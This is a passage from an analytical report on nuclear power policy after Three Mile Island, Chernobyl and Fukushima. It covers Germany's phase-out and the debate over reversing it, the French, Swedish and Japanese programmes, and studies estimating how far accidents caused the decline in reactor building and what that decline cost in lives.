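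The decision is still disputed. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Habecks Ex-Staatssekretär räumt ein*, an internal economics ministry email from 2022 listed lower electricity prices, a safer grid and a small saving of gas as advantages of keeping the reactors. Patrick Graichen, the ministry's state secretary at the time, conceded in November 2026 that the reactors would have provided more relatively cheap electricity. He refused to call the exit a mistake, because he gave more weight to the risk of an accident.

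Closing the last three reactors seems to have raised wholesale prices only modestly. The Halle Institute for Economic Research estimated in 2024 that prices between mid-April and December 2023 would have been 1 to 8% lower, or about €1 to €7 per megawatt-hour, if the reactors had kept running. The difference was largest in October, when demand was high and there was little wind and sun. The institute did not estimate the net cost to the economy, which would also have to include fuel, maintenance and safety work.

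### What the phase-out cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the much larger closures that followed Fukushima. They used hourly power plant records to train a machine-learning model that predicted what each plant would do under given conditions of demand and supply, then compared Germany after the closures with a simulated Germany that had kept the reactors. They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, and estimated the social cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels.

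Their first estimate, in the working paper Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), was higher, at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths. Many people know the study through this version because the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted its figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Dividing the portion of the total that comes from deaths by 1,100 gives at least $7.6 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on preventing a death. The working paper also found that electricity prices rose, which increased most producers' profits at consumers' expense, as World Nuclear News reported in *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

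If 1,100 is about right, air pollution from the phase-out killed more people in three years than the evacuation of Fukushima did. But, like the high estimates for Chernobyl, the figure is not a count of identified victims. The evidence on air pollution is much better than that on tiny doses of radiation, but the exact total is still uncertain.

Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. The world has had about one core-damage accident per 3,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the eight reactors that closed in 2011 would have had an accident about once in 375 years. Even at the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost, €3 billion a year, closing them would pay off only if an accident cost more than €1.1 trillion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost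 of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, which was less than €200 billion. An accident in crowded western Germany might well cost more than that, but it would need to cost about six times as much for the closures to pay off.

Defenders of the phase-out usually reply that renewables replaced the reactors. According to German energy statistics, annual nuclear output fell by about 65 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2017, while renewable output rose by about 110. Coal-fired output fell slightly over the same period, and Germany exported more electricity than before. On this view, the extra coal power and imports that the study describes never occurred.

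These figures are consistent with the study, which compares Germany with how it would have been without the phase-out, rather than with Germany in 2010. If the reactors had kept running while renewables grew just as fast, Germany would have burned less coal and exported more electricity. The dispute is therefore about whether the phase-out made renewables grow faster. The official target suggests that it didn't. In September 2010, while planning to keep its reactors, the government aimed for 35% renewable electricity by 2020. It kept that target after Fukushima, but Germany reached about 45%. The phase-out may have helped by uniting the parties behind wind and solar power, or by keeping prices higher for investors, but it would have to explain a large share of the growth to cancel out the cost.

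*Perspectives on nuclear power*, by Weibezahn, Steigerwald and colleagues, makes a case for renewables that does not depend on the events of 2011. It finds that systems built around renewables, with storage and flexible demand, are the cheapest way to cut emissions, and that new reactors would add little. It cites German estimates from 2024 of €136 to €499 per megawatt-hour for new nuclear power and €43 to €92 for onshore wind. Mark Jacobson, a co-author, has long argued for energy systems that run entirely on renewables, but the high cost of recent Western reactors is not in doubt. This is good evidence against building new plants, but it has little bearing on closing old ones, whose owners had already paid for them.

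Weibezahn and colleagues also report that Germany generated 501 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 57% from renewables and 43% from fossil fuels. Under the 2010 extension, the ten newer reactors would still have been running and could have produced about 100 terawatt-hours, nearly half the amount generated from fossil fuels. Under the 2002 law, all ten would have closed by then.

The main difficulty in blaming Fukushima for the whole cost is that the study assumes the reactors would otherwise have stayed open, although most of the oldest ones had little left of their original allowances. Much of the cost is due to the accident only if the extension would have survived without it. If the extension would have failed anyway, that part is due to Schröder's government.

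### The debate on reversal

Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in 2025, called the decision to exit nuclear power "irreversible" in March 2026 and said he regretted it, according to dpa-AFX's *Merz* (2026). He also said he agreed with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, that turning away from nuclear power had been a strategic mistake. His government is relying instead on grid expansion and on new gas plants for times without wind and sun. His coalition partners, the Social Democrats, negotiated the original exit.

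Chancellor Merz's own party is less settled. In April Jens Spahn, who leads the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, called for a debate on restarting reactors and cited studies that put the investment at €9 billion to €10 billion. Merz replied that correcting the phase-out decision would not solve any of the country's current supply problems and was a question for the longer term, according to watson's *Merz*. He insisted that he and Spahn agreed completely. The far-right Alternative for Germany had proposed a restart in March, according to *歐洲能源變局* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. The report also found that people who had grown up in the anti-nuclear movement were firmly against a restart.

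In June a group of former plant managers wrote to Merz that the recently closed reactors could technically run again. They cited a report in which Radiant Energy Group, a consultancy, and the German pro-nuclear group Nuklearia claim that up to 14 reactors could return and that private investors would pay for the work without subsidies. The managers admitted that the present owners have no interest in running reactors, but blamed this on electricity market rules and said that only nuclear law was keeping other investors away. The bank LBBW was less optimistic in a May 2025 study, putting the cost of reactivating six reactors at €21 billion to €42 billion, or about €5 billion each on its middle estimate. That is a lot for plants designed in the 1970s and 1980s, though probably still less than a new large reactor would cost in western Europe.

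Small modular reactors are the other hope, but even the economics ministry's experts apparently consider them not yet ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). In November the minister, Katherina Reiche, was planning to bring coal and oil plants back from the reserve temporarily, as reported in *Reiche will Reserve-Kohlekraftwerke befristet zurückholen* (2026). Later that month the expert council of the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026).

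Germany has moved further on nuclear fuel than on reactors. The government reportedly wants to buy the one-third stake that E.ON and RWE hold in Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, and next year's budget contains €4 billion for the energy sector with no stated purpose. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) explains that the phase-out left the two utilities with no use for the company. The motive for the purchase seems partly military. Deutschlandfunk's *Militärische Bedeutung* (2026) reports that Urenco is due to enrich uranium for British nuclear submarines, and that Germany has no ambition to acquire nuclear weapons itself.

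Other countries are putting pressure on Germany's position. Spain, which had planned its own phase-out partly on the German model, elected parties that favour nuclear power on 29 November, and Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treats Germany as the main open question in Europe. Hospodářské noviny's *Vrací se Němci k jádru?*, a Czech report on the Urenco plan, still rates the chance of Germany building reactors again as minimal. Restarting old reactors would have to begin soon, because all of them are now at some stage of decommissioning. The Radiant report assumes that the dismantling stops in January 2027, but the Bundestag would first have to change the nuclear law again.

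## Countries whose programmes continued: France, Sweden and Japan

France connected about 20 reactors to the grid between the Chernobyl accident and the end of 1999. By then Italy had closed all its plants, and Germany had not connected a new reactor for ten years. After Three Mile Island, Sweden's parliament set a date for closing every reactor, but six of the country's twelve still run. Japan never adopted a phase-out after its own accident in 2011, but utilities there have restarted fewer than a third of the reactors they had before it.

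### France

The French programme grew out of the oil shock of 1973. France had almost no oil, little gas and dwindling coal, and oil-fired plants produced around 40% of its electricity. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned utility, would order 13 large reactors within two years. Parliament did not vote on the plan. Reactors suited a country that imported most of its fuel because, as Mattsson notes, a utility can easily keep a reserve of uranium.

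Opponents had very few ways to stop the programme. EDF borrowed with state backing, so there were no private investors for opponents to scare off. The central government approved each site after a public inquiry whose findings did not bind it, and the regions had none of the powers that German states used. French citizens could not force a referendum, as Italians could. Municipalities that accepted a plant collected large sums in local business tax.

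Many people nevertheless opposed the programme. In July 1977 tens of thousands marched on Creys-Malville, the site of the Superphénix reactor, and a police grenade killed one marcher. At Plogoff in Brittany, residents fought a planned plant for years, and François Mitterrand cancelled it after he won the presidency in 1981. But his Socialist government continued most of the programme. Its Communist partners supported nuclear power, as did the largest union at EDF and the main parties of the right, so French voters alarmed by Chernobyl had no large anti-nuclear party to vote for.

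On 6 May 1986 the French agriculture ministry wrongly said that distance had completely spared France from Chernobyl's fallout. The scandal damaged trust in the country's nuclear officials for years, but it gave opponents of nuclear power no new way to stop a reactor.

Still, France's record after 1986 is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of the 20 reactors were under construction before the accident. Construction began on about nine reactors in 1979, the year of Three Mile Island, but on only four in 1982 and one in 1985. After Chernobyl it began on two more, at Civaux in 1988 and 1991, and then on none until 2007. The accident therefore tested whether France would finish its reactors, but it could hardly test whether EDF would keep ordering them, because EDF had almost stopped.

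EDF had stopped ordering reactors mainly because it had enough. In the mid-1970s its forecasters expected France to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but the country used less than half of that. American utilities that made the same mistake cancelled their half-built plants, whereas EDF finished its own and exported the surplus electricity. By about 1990 reactors supplied around three-quarters of French electricity, and since nearly all of them were new, none would need replacing for decades.

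Anti-nuclear politics later reached the French government through coalitions. The Socialists governed with the Greens from 1997 and closed Superphénix. After Fukushima, François Hollande promised in his 2012 campaign to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from 75% to 50% by 2025, and parliament wrote the target into law in 2015. Only the two reactors at Fessenheim closed as a result, in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron's government postponed the target by ten years, and parliament dropped it in 2023.

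The long gap in orders has probably cost France more than any accident abroad. EDF began one new reactor at Flamanville in 2007, budgeted at €3.3 billion and due for completion in 2012. Few of the people working on it had built one before. The reactor joined the grid in December 2024, and the state audit office, the Cour des Comptes, puts the total cost at €23.7 billion, according to Valori's *Nucleare, continua la saga senza fine dei reattori Epr francesi*, an article in an Italian outlet critical of nuclear power.

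In February 2022 Macron announced six reactors of a simplified design, the EPR2, with an option for eight more. EDF plans to build them in pairs at Penly, Gravelines and Bugey. All three sites already have reactors, so EDF avoids the search for willing towns that defeated the Italian programme. World Nuclear News' *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations* (2026) reported that the government let EDF start preparing the ground at Gravelines in August 2026.

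Money is the main difficulty. The estimated cost of the six reactors, in 2020 prices, rose from €51.7 billion in 2021 to €67.4 billion in 2023 and €72.8 billion in late 2025, according to *72,8 milliards d'euros : Bruxelles pose ses conditions au nucléaire français* (2026). The first reactor was due around 2035 and is now due in 2038. The state would lend up to 60% of the construction cost and, for forty years, top up EDF's income whenever the market price of electricity fell below an agreed level. EDF's dominance made the programme of the 1970s possible, but it is now a legal obstacle to repeating it. In March 2026 the European Commission opened an inquiry into the plan because it feared that the aid would strengthen a company that already generates more than 75% of French electricity.

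In November the Cour des Comptes warned that EDF might struggle to fund the EPR2 reactors if electricity prices stay low, according to World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026). That month EDF was close to agreeing a civil engineering contract worth about €14 billion and was still due to make its final investment decision by the end of the year, according to Batiweb's *EDF négocie un contrat de génie civil de 14 milliards d’euros*.

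### Sweden

Sweden had six working reactors and six under construction when Three Mile Island split its government. Of the three parties in the coalition, the Moderates supported nuclear power, the Centre Party opposed it and the People's Party was somewhere in between. They passed the question to the voters in a nonbinding referendum in March 1980. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, gives the three options and the results:

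| Option | Proposal | Main supporters | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use reactors until other sources can replace them | Moderates | 18.9% |
| 2 | The same, with state ownership of the plants | Social Democrats, People's Party | 39.1% |
| 3 | Close all reactors within ten years | Centre Party, Left Party, many Social Democrats | 38.7% |

The remaining 3.3% cast blank votes. No option would have kept nuclear power permanently, but 58% chose one of the two that kept it for the time being. Parliament then decided that the last reactor should close by 2010. Engineers at the time expected a reactor to last about 25 years, and the newest was due to open in 1985. An accident had caused the referendum, but the immediate result of the vote was that utilities finished all six reactors under construction, which doubled the size of the fleet.

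Chernobyl affected Sweden much more directly. About 5% of the caesium released landed there, and officials restricted the sale of meat, fish, berries and mushrooms from the worst-affected areas. Almost all of the fallout fell with rain, so some municipalities received a great deal and others almost none. Mehic, an economist, used these differences to measure the accident's effect on the vote for the Green Party, which campaigners had founded a year after the referendum.

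He used aircraft measurements of fallout, taken over every municipality in May and June 1986. For each of 279 municipalities, he compared the Green vote with its level in 1985, the last election before the accident, and tested whether it had risen more where more caesium fell. In the 1988 election, a municipality with one standard deviation more fallout had a Green vote 0.19 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread, here between municipalities.) Where contamination exceeded 37 kilobecquerels per square metre, a common threshold, the Green vote was about one standard deviation higher. The effect was smaller in 1991 and 1994 and then disappeared.

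As a check, Mehic tested whether fallout was related to the change in the Green vote between 1982 and 1985, before the accident, and found that it was not. The new Green voters came mostly from the governing Social Democrats, and turnout didn't change. Surveys from those years suggest that people in contaminated areas worried more than others about cancer and air and water quality, but no more about an accident at a Swedish reactor. The difference was generally larger among people who read a newspaper almost every day.

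The Greens rose from 1.5% of the national vote in 1985 to 5.5% in 1988, enough to enter parliament for the first time. Mehic's method can't measure how much of that rise was due to Chernobyl, because it only compares more and less contaminated places and would miss any alarm that Swedes felt equally everywhere. The deaths of thousands of seals along the west coast in 1988, which many people blamed on pollution, also helped the Greens.

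The change in votes had little effect on Sweden's reactors. Three months before the 1988 election, parliament had decided to close the first two reactors in 1995 and 1996, but it abandoned those dates in 1991. Nuclear power supplied about half of the country's electricity, and the Social Democrats had close ties to a union whose members worked in steel and paper mills, which used a lot of electricity.

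In 1997 the Social Democrats, the Centre Party and the Left Party agreed to drop the 2010 deadline but close both reactors at Barsebäck. The plant was about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen and had annoyed Danish governments for years. Its owner, Sydkraft, fought the decision in court and lost. The first reactor closed in November 1999. The second ran until May 2005 because parliament had made its closure conditional on replacing the electricity, and the government couldn't show until then that it had met this condition.

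Four more Swedish reactors closed between 2015 and 2020. Their owners blamed low electricity prices and a tax on reactor capacity that had risen steeply. Low prices alone might not have closed the reactors, and the tax was a political choice, but accidents had little to do with the closures. Mehic found no increase in the Green vote between the 2010 election, before Fukushima, and the 2014 election, after it.

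Sweden's last reactor was supposed to close in 2010, but that June parliament voted 174 to 172 to let utilities replace old reactors with new ones. Few companies were interested until Ulf Kristersson's government offered state money. In June 2026 the government decided to take 60% of Videberg Kraft, a company that plans three small modular reactors, totalling just over 1,400 megawatts, beside the existing plant at Ringhals, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026). Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026) mentions estimates of around €40 billion. Per megawatt, that is several times what France expects to pay, so the figure may cover more than construction. The government expects the European Commission to approve the aid in late 2027.

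Other companies have applied for the same support. Studsvik, a nuclear services company, applied in June (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen tar emot ny ansökan om statligt stöd till kärnkraft*, 2026), and a newly founded company applied in August (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen tar emot ansökan om stöd till nytt kärnkraftsprojekt*, 2026).

Kristersson's second government, which took office in early December, also plans to increase nuclear output, according to Стандарт's *Швеция с ново правителство след 78 дни политическа криза. Жените са мнозинство*. One of its four parties, the Centre Party, was the first large Swedish party to demand an end to nuclear power, but gave up that position after the 2002 election.

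### Japan

Japan had 54 reactors in March 2011, which supplied around 30% of its electricity. The government's 2010 plan called for at least 14 more by 2030. No law ever closed the reactors. In May 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked Chūbu Electric Power to stop its Hamaoka plant, which stands in an area at high risk of a major earthquake. The others kept running until their next routine inspection, which came about every thirteen months, and then couldn't get permission to restart. The last one stopped in May 2012, leaving Japan without nuclear electricity for the first time in 42 years.

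Japan's old regulator had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Parliament replaced it with the independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. In July 2013 the new regulator introduced much tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and terrorist attacks, and applied them to all existing reactors as well as new ones. Two reactors at Ōi had restarted in July 2012 under temporary rules, but they stopped again in September 2013, and Japan then went almost two years without nuclear power.

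Restarts under the new standards began in August 2015. The table uses the dates in *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

| Year | Reactors restarted | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sendai 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2016 | Takahama 3 and 4, Ikata 3 | 5 |
| 2018 | Ōi 3 and 4, Genkai 3 and 4 | 9 |
| 2021 | Mihama 3 | 10 |
| 2023 | Takahama 1 and 2 | 12 |
| 2024 | Onagawa 2, Shimane 2 | 14 |
| 2026 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | 15 |

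Japanese utilities have permanently retired 21 of the original 54 reactors. Ten were in Fukushima prefecture, and most of the others were old units that would have cost too much to upgrade. Fifteen of the remaining 33 have restarted, and another seven were seeking approval in November, according to UA.News' *TEPCO delays reactor restart at world’s largest nuclear plant*.

The new standards only partly explain why this has taken so long. By custom, a utility also waits for the governor of the prefecture to agree, and courts have intervened too. In March 2016, within weeks of the two Takahama reactors restarting, a district court ordered them to stop, and a higher court took a year to overturn the order. Japan's government is about as centralised as France's, and the Liberal Democrats, who have governed for most of the period since the accident, support nuclear power. But after 2011 governors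 and judges could each hold up a reactor, an obstacle French officials did not face in the 1980s.

A Japanese nuclear plant may need several separate approvals to restart, as Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata prefecture did. The plant is the largest in the world and belongs to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also ran Fukushima Daiichi. Two of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's seven reactors passed their safety review in December 2017. In 2021 the regulator banned TEPCO from running them because of security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The regulator lifted the ban in late 2023. Niigata's governor agreed to a restart in November 2025, and Unit 6 started in January 2026 after nearly fourteen years offline.

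Unit 6 may have to stop again if TEPCO doesn't finish a backup facility against terrorist attacks by April 2031. Unit 7 can't restart until it has one too, and TEPCO said in November that the work would take at least a year longer than planned, partly because of labour shortages, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant*. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that the plant's cooling pools for used fuel will be full within five years, as will those of two other plants, and that Japan has no workable plan for permanent disposal.

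Japan's nuclear policy has changed faster than its number of working reactors. From 2014 the government's energy plans promised to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. A 2023 law let reactors run for more than 60 years in some cases. In February 2025 a new plan dropped the promise and called for maximum use of existing plants, partly because AI data centres are expected to need a lot of electricity. In July 2026 the government said it wanted to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

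Then problems at the Hamaoka plant set the plans back. In January Chūbu Electric admitted that it might have understated the earthquake risk in its safety review, and in July the regulator said the company had tried to hide evidence from investigators. Chūbu's president and chairman resigned in September, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors. This supports the case for a strict regulator, since a quicker review might have let the reactors restart on the basis of false data.

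Caution also did harm. Utilities replaced the lost electricity by burning more imported gas, oil and coal, which raised prices. Each region had its own electricity monopoly at the time, and prices rose by different amounts, as much as 38% in some places. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) used these differences to estimate how much less electricity people used and how many more died in cold weather because of the higher prices. They found that people heated their homes less and that more of them died during very cold spells.

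In a 2019 working paper, Neidell and colleagues estimated that the shutdown caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of Japan's population. The same rate nationwide would mean about 4,500 deaths. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident, but only the national figure exceeds the 2,313 deaths that the Japanese authorities now attribute to the evacuation. The national figure is uncertain because many homes in smaller towns burn kerosene for heat, so the rate from the large cities may not apply there.

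Not all of the price rise was due to the shutdown. Oil and gas were expensive worldwide, and Japan would have burned plenty of both anyway. The government was also urging people to save electricity, so some may have turned down the heating regardless of price. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which made up most of the cost that Jarvis and colleagues found in Germany. The direction of the effect is convincing, but the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

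### Five other countries

Of the five countries in the table, only Taiwan has since closed all its reactors. South Korea kept building reactors after 2011 and adopted a phase-out policy only six years later, under a new president who had campaigned on it. Fukushima alone therefore can't have been enough to cause the change.

| Country | Decision after Fukushima | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | In 2011 the government decided not to replace its five reactors. Voters approved a ban on new ones in 2017. | One reactor closed in 2019. The owner of two others plans to close them in 2032 and 2033, but the law sets no closing dates. In August 2025 the government proposed lifting the ban. |
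| Belgium | Kept its 2003 phase-out law, with some delays. | Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025. Two reactors have permission to run until 2035. |
| Taiwan | In 2011 the government ruled out longer lives for existing reactors. In 2014 it stopped work on a nearly finished plant. | The last reactor closed in May 2025. A referendum on restarting it that August won a majority but fell short of the required number of votes. The state utility is studying a restart. |
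| South Korea | Continued to build. President Moon Jae-in began a phase-out in 2017. | His successor reversed it in 2022. The 2025 electricity plan includes two new large reactors. |
| China | Suspended approvals of new plants in March 2011 and resumed them in October 2012, at coastal sites only. | Approved about ten reactors a year from 2022 to 2025. |

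## How much of the decline the accidents caused

In the 15 years before Chernobyl, about 20 new reactors a year joined the world's grids. Five years after the accident the figure was four, according to Scientific American. The timing fits, but some national programmes were already slowing. By 1986 American utilities had ordered no reactors for eight years, EDF had almost stopped ordering in France, and Italy couldn't find towns that would accept its plants. Researchers' estimates of how much of the decline the accidents caused depend heavily on whether they count working reactors, construction starts or countries getting their first plant.

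### Working reactors

Makarin and colleagues make the strongest statistical case that Chernobyl contributed to the decline. Their preliminary July 2024 paper covers the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant and measures how many working reactors each country gained or lost every year. They class 15 of the countries as democracies, using a standard democracy score for 1985. These 15 had 294 of the world's 363 reactors that year. The table gives the change in yearly growth after the accident, in reactors per country.

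| Method | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of before and after | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Allowing for income per head | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Allowing for each country's own trend | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Even the smallest figure for democracies amounts to about ten fewer reactors a year across the group.

Because the method has no comparison group, its estimate of the accident's effect includes the effects of everything else that changed after 1986, such as slower growth in electricity demand. The larger estimates also depend on the assumption that countries would have added reactors faster and faster as they grew richer. France is a clear counterexample, since it had more reactors than it needed by the late 1980s.

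The split between democracies and other countries is also weaker evidence than it looks. South Korea and Taiwan both count as undemocratic because of their scores in 1985. South Korea became a democracy two years later and went on building, probably because demand was growing quickly and it had little fuel of its own. China, Iran and Bangladesh had no working reactors in 1986, so they had no growth that could slow. The one bias in the other direction comes from leaving out Poland, which abandoned a half-built plant at Żarnowiec in 1990. It isn't among the 34 countries because it never finished a plant.

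### Coal, oil and the uses of an accident

Makarin and colleagues think that fossil-fuel interests in democracies turned public fear of reactors into policy. They tracked US campaign donations from 381 coal, oil and gas companies between 1979 and 2014. Compared with other firms, these companies gave about 40% more in the 1986 election cycle, 49% more over the following decade and 145% more after Fukushima. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more of this money tended to miss votes on nuclear bills. Afterwards they tended to vote against nuclear power, mostly when the vote was close.

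The rise in donations after Chernobyl came mainly from more companies giving, since the increase among companies that gave anything was not statistically significant. The 1986 cycle had also begun almost 16 months before the accident, and oil prices collapsed that winter, which gave oil companies other reasons to seek support in Congress. As for the votes, only seven of the 37 bills that Makarin and colleagues class as high-stakes dealt with building, licensing or closing reactors. Most concerned international agreements or research budgets. A hostile Congress could make it harder to run existing plants, but no utility was ordering new reactors for it to stop.

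They also studied the leading newspapers in each state for six months before and after the accident. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising after it, but papers that already depended more on their advertising printed more articles against nuclear power. Papers where the companies' share of advertising was twice as large printed over 20% more such articles. Editors may have been protecting their income. But papers with many coal and oil advertisements presumably also had many readers who worked in those industries, so it's hard to tell the two influences apart.

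The British evidence is cleaner because mining unions officially sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, these MPs each made about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year than other MPs. The average MP made one every four years. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such rise. The miners had lost a long strike against Margaret Thatcher's government in 1985, and the government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. The extra speeches began in 1987, as a general election approached. This is good evidence that the miners' allies used the accident, but much weaker evidence that they stopped any reactors, since Labour was in opposition and Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power.

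### Twelve years from order to grid

The main difficulty with counting working reactors is that they take years to complete. *Why Some Nations Choose Nuclear Power*, from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, puts planning and building at about ten years, and by 1980 the American average was around twelve. A US reactor ordered in 1973 that took 12 years to build would have joined the grid in 1985.

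American utilities ordered 39 reactors in 1972, more than 40 in 1973, and only 11 from 1975 to 1978. If every order had led to a reactor 12 years later, 39 would have joined the grid in 1984, more than 40 in 1985, and an average of fewer than three a year from 1987 to 1990. In fact utilities cancelled every order placed after 1973, so the 11 later orders produced no reactors. The dates of grid connection alone would show a sharp drop just after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, even though the drop resulted from decisions utilities had made more than ten years earlier.

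Construction times varied a great deal, so the collapse in orders should have led to a decline over several years rather than a sudden drop, and that is roughly what happened. According to federal energy statistics, the United States had 96 reactors at the end of 1985 and 112 in 1990, after which the number fell slowly. Marginal Revolution's claim that Chernobyl ended American construction goes too far, because utilities kept finishing plants for years.

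Makarin and colleagues estimate that the United States lost 173 reactors because of Chernobyl. Poberejsky and Gex, using a different method, attribute a loss of about 200 to Three Mile Island. The two counts must include largely the same reactors. Both groups assume the country would otherwise have kept building at something like its earlier pace, and they blame one accident for the whole shortfall, although orders had slumped before either one.

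Other data could separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If orders had already collapsed | If Chernobyl caused the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and construction starts | They fall in the 1970s | They hold up until April 1986 and then fall |
| Reactors under construction in April 1986 | Owners finish about as many as before, about as quickly | Owners abandon more of them or take longer |
| Countries that ordered late | New reactors keep arriving into the 1990s | New reactors stop arriving there too |

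The last row supports the collapse in orders as the explanation, at least for France, which had ordered late and connected about 20 reactors after Chernobyl. The evidence on half-built reactors conflicts. Qian found longer construction delays in democracies after the accident, whereas an earlier study by Zsuzsanna Csereklyei and colleagues found that accidents did not delay construction. A monthly record of progress on every reactor under construction in 1986 might settle the question.

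### Construction starts and first reactors

Construction starts are a better guide to an accident's effect than grid connections because they come much sooner after an order. In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, Csereklyei (2013) used them to study 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She measured the reactor capacity each country began building each year, controlling for its energy use and the capacity it had started the year before. She published the main findings in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (2014).

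Csereklyei found that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, while Three Mile Island reduced them only in the United States. Chernobyl's effect seemed to end in China in 1995, India in 1999 and South Korea in 2005, but lasted until at least 2009 in Belgium, Canada and Germany. When she analysed the United States alone, she found a very large effect from Three Mile Island and none from Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues reach almost the opposite result for the United States, because construction starts had stopped falling by the time of Chernobyl, while grid connections were only beginning to fall.

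Her method probably finds too many effects. She didn't know how long an accident's influence would last, so she tried more than 30,000 combinations of durations for each country and kept the one that fitted best. This made a 1969 accident at Lucens, a small experimental reactor in Switzerland, appear to slow construction in China until 2004, which she admits is unlikely. She also estimates that new capacity would have been 82% higher each year without Chernobyl, but such percentages are unstable because most countries began no construction in most years.

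After allowing for energy use, Csereklyei finds that worldwide construction starts began to weaken in 1976–77, two to three years before Three Mile Island, and fell below average for good in 1986. The 1986 drop is harder to explain without Chernobyl, because the American collapse should have finished reducing starts by the early 1980s. Part of the drop came from France, where she thinks spare capacity may have mattered more than the accident.

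Other researchers have looked at whether countries build reactors at all. Fuhrmann (2012), in *Splitting Atoms*, found that major accidents made construction substantially less likely, especially in democracies and in countries with no earlier investment in nuclear power. Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, found that accidents played "only a minor role" in when countries connected their first large reactor to the grid. Fast-growing demand for electricity, a large economy, dependence on imported energy and close ties with a country that sells reactors mattered more. They argue that few newcomers appeared in the early 1990s because few countries were left that both needed reactors and could build them.

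| Study | Countries and years | What it counts | Effect of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makarin and colleagues | 34, up to 2020 | Yearly change in working reactors | Large after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies |
| Csereklyei | 31, 1965–2009 | Capacity of construction starts | Chernobyl worldwide; Three Mile Island only in the US |
| Fuhrmann | 129, 1965–2000 | Whether a country builds reactors | Substantial, mostly in democracies and newcomers |
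| Brutschin and colleagues | 79, 1950–2018 | First large reactor on the grid | Minor |

Fuhrmann and Brutschin disagree about newcomer countries, perhaps because a first grid connection reflects a decision from about ten years earlier, which makes the effect of an accident in any particular year harder to detect.

Lower-than-expected demand for electricity seems to be the strongest alternative explanation for the decline. In 1974 American planners expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. According to Scientific American, about 500 would have been enough to generate all the electricity Americans actually used that year. Most of those plans would have been cancelled even without an accident. Chernobyl probably reduced construction starts in western Europe, and it kept some countries from resuming later, but the 389 unbuilt reactors that Makarin and colleagues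 attribute to it look like an upper limit.

### What the missing reactors cost

Makarin and colleagues get 389 by multiplying 0.301 fewer reactors a year by 34 countries and 38 years. They estimate that each extra plant would have saved about 816,000 years of life through cleaner air, for a total of 318 million years of life. They write that the number "should not be interpreted literally" and offer it to illustrate the scale of the harm.

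The researchers estimated the saving per plant from satellite measurements of haze, from 2001 onwards, over the city nearest to each nuclear plant. Haze fell by more than 15% once a plant began working. They converted this into fine-particle pollution, and then into life expectancy using an index that Marginal Revolution considers "on the high side", though it accepts the conclusion. The units also seem mismatched, because the saving is for a whole plant and the 389 are individual reactors, and many plants have two or more.

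An older American estimate suggests that reactors save far fewer years of life. According to Scientific American, a 2010 National Research Council study found that replacing the 104 US reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. If that meant 10,000 deaths, each 12 years early, each reactor would save about 1,150 years of life annually, or 70,000 over a 60-year working life, less than a tenth of Makarin and colleagues' figure. On that basis the 389 reactors would have saved about 27 million years of life rather than 318 million.

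More reactors would also have meant more accidents. Makarin and colleagues say they can't quantify this, but a rough estimate is possible. If 389 reactors had joined the grid steadily over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years. At the historical rate of one core-damage accident per 3,000 reactor-years, they would have had two or three accidents. Even if each one killed 93,000 people, Greenpeace's estimate for Chernobyl, and each death took 20 years of life, the loss would be under 5 million years. So the missing reactors would probably have saved far more lives than they took, although this leaves out evacuations, abandoned land and cleanup. The comparison comes out the same if Chernobyl stopped only 40 reactors, because the gains and losses shrink together.

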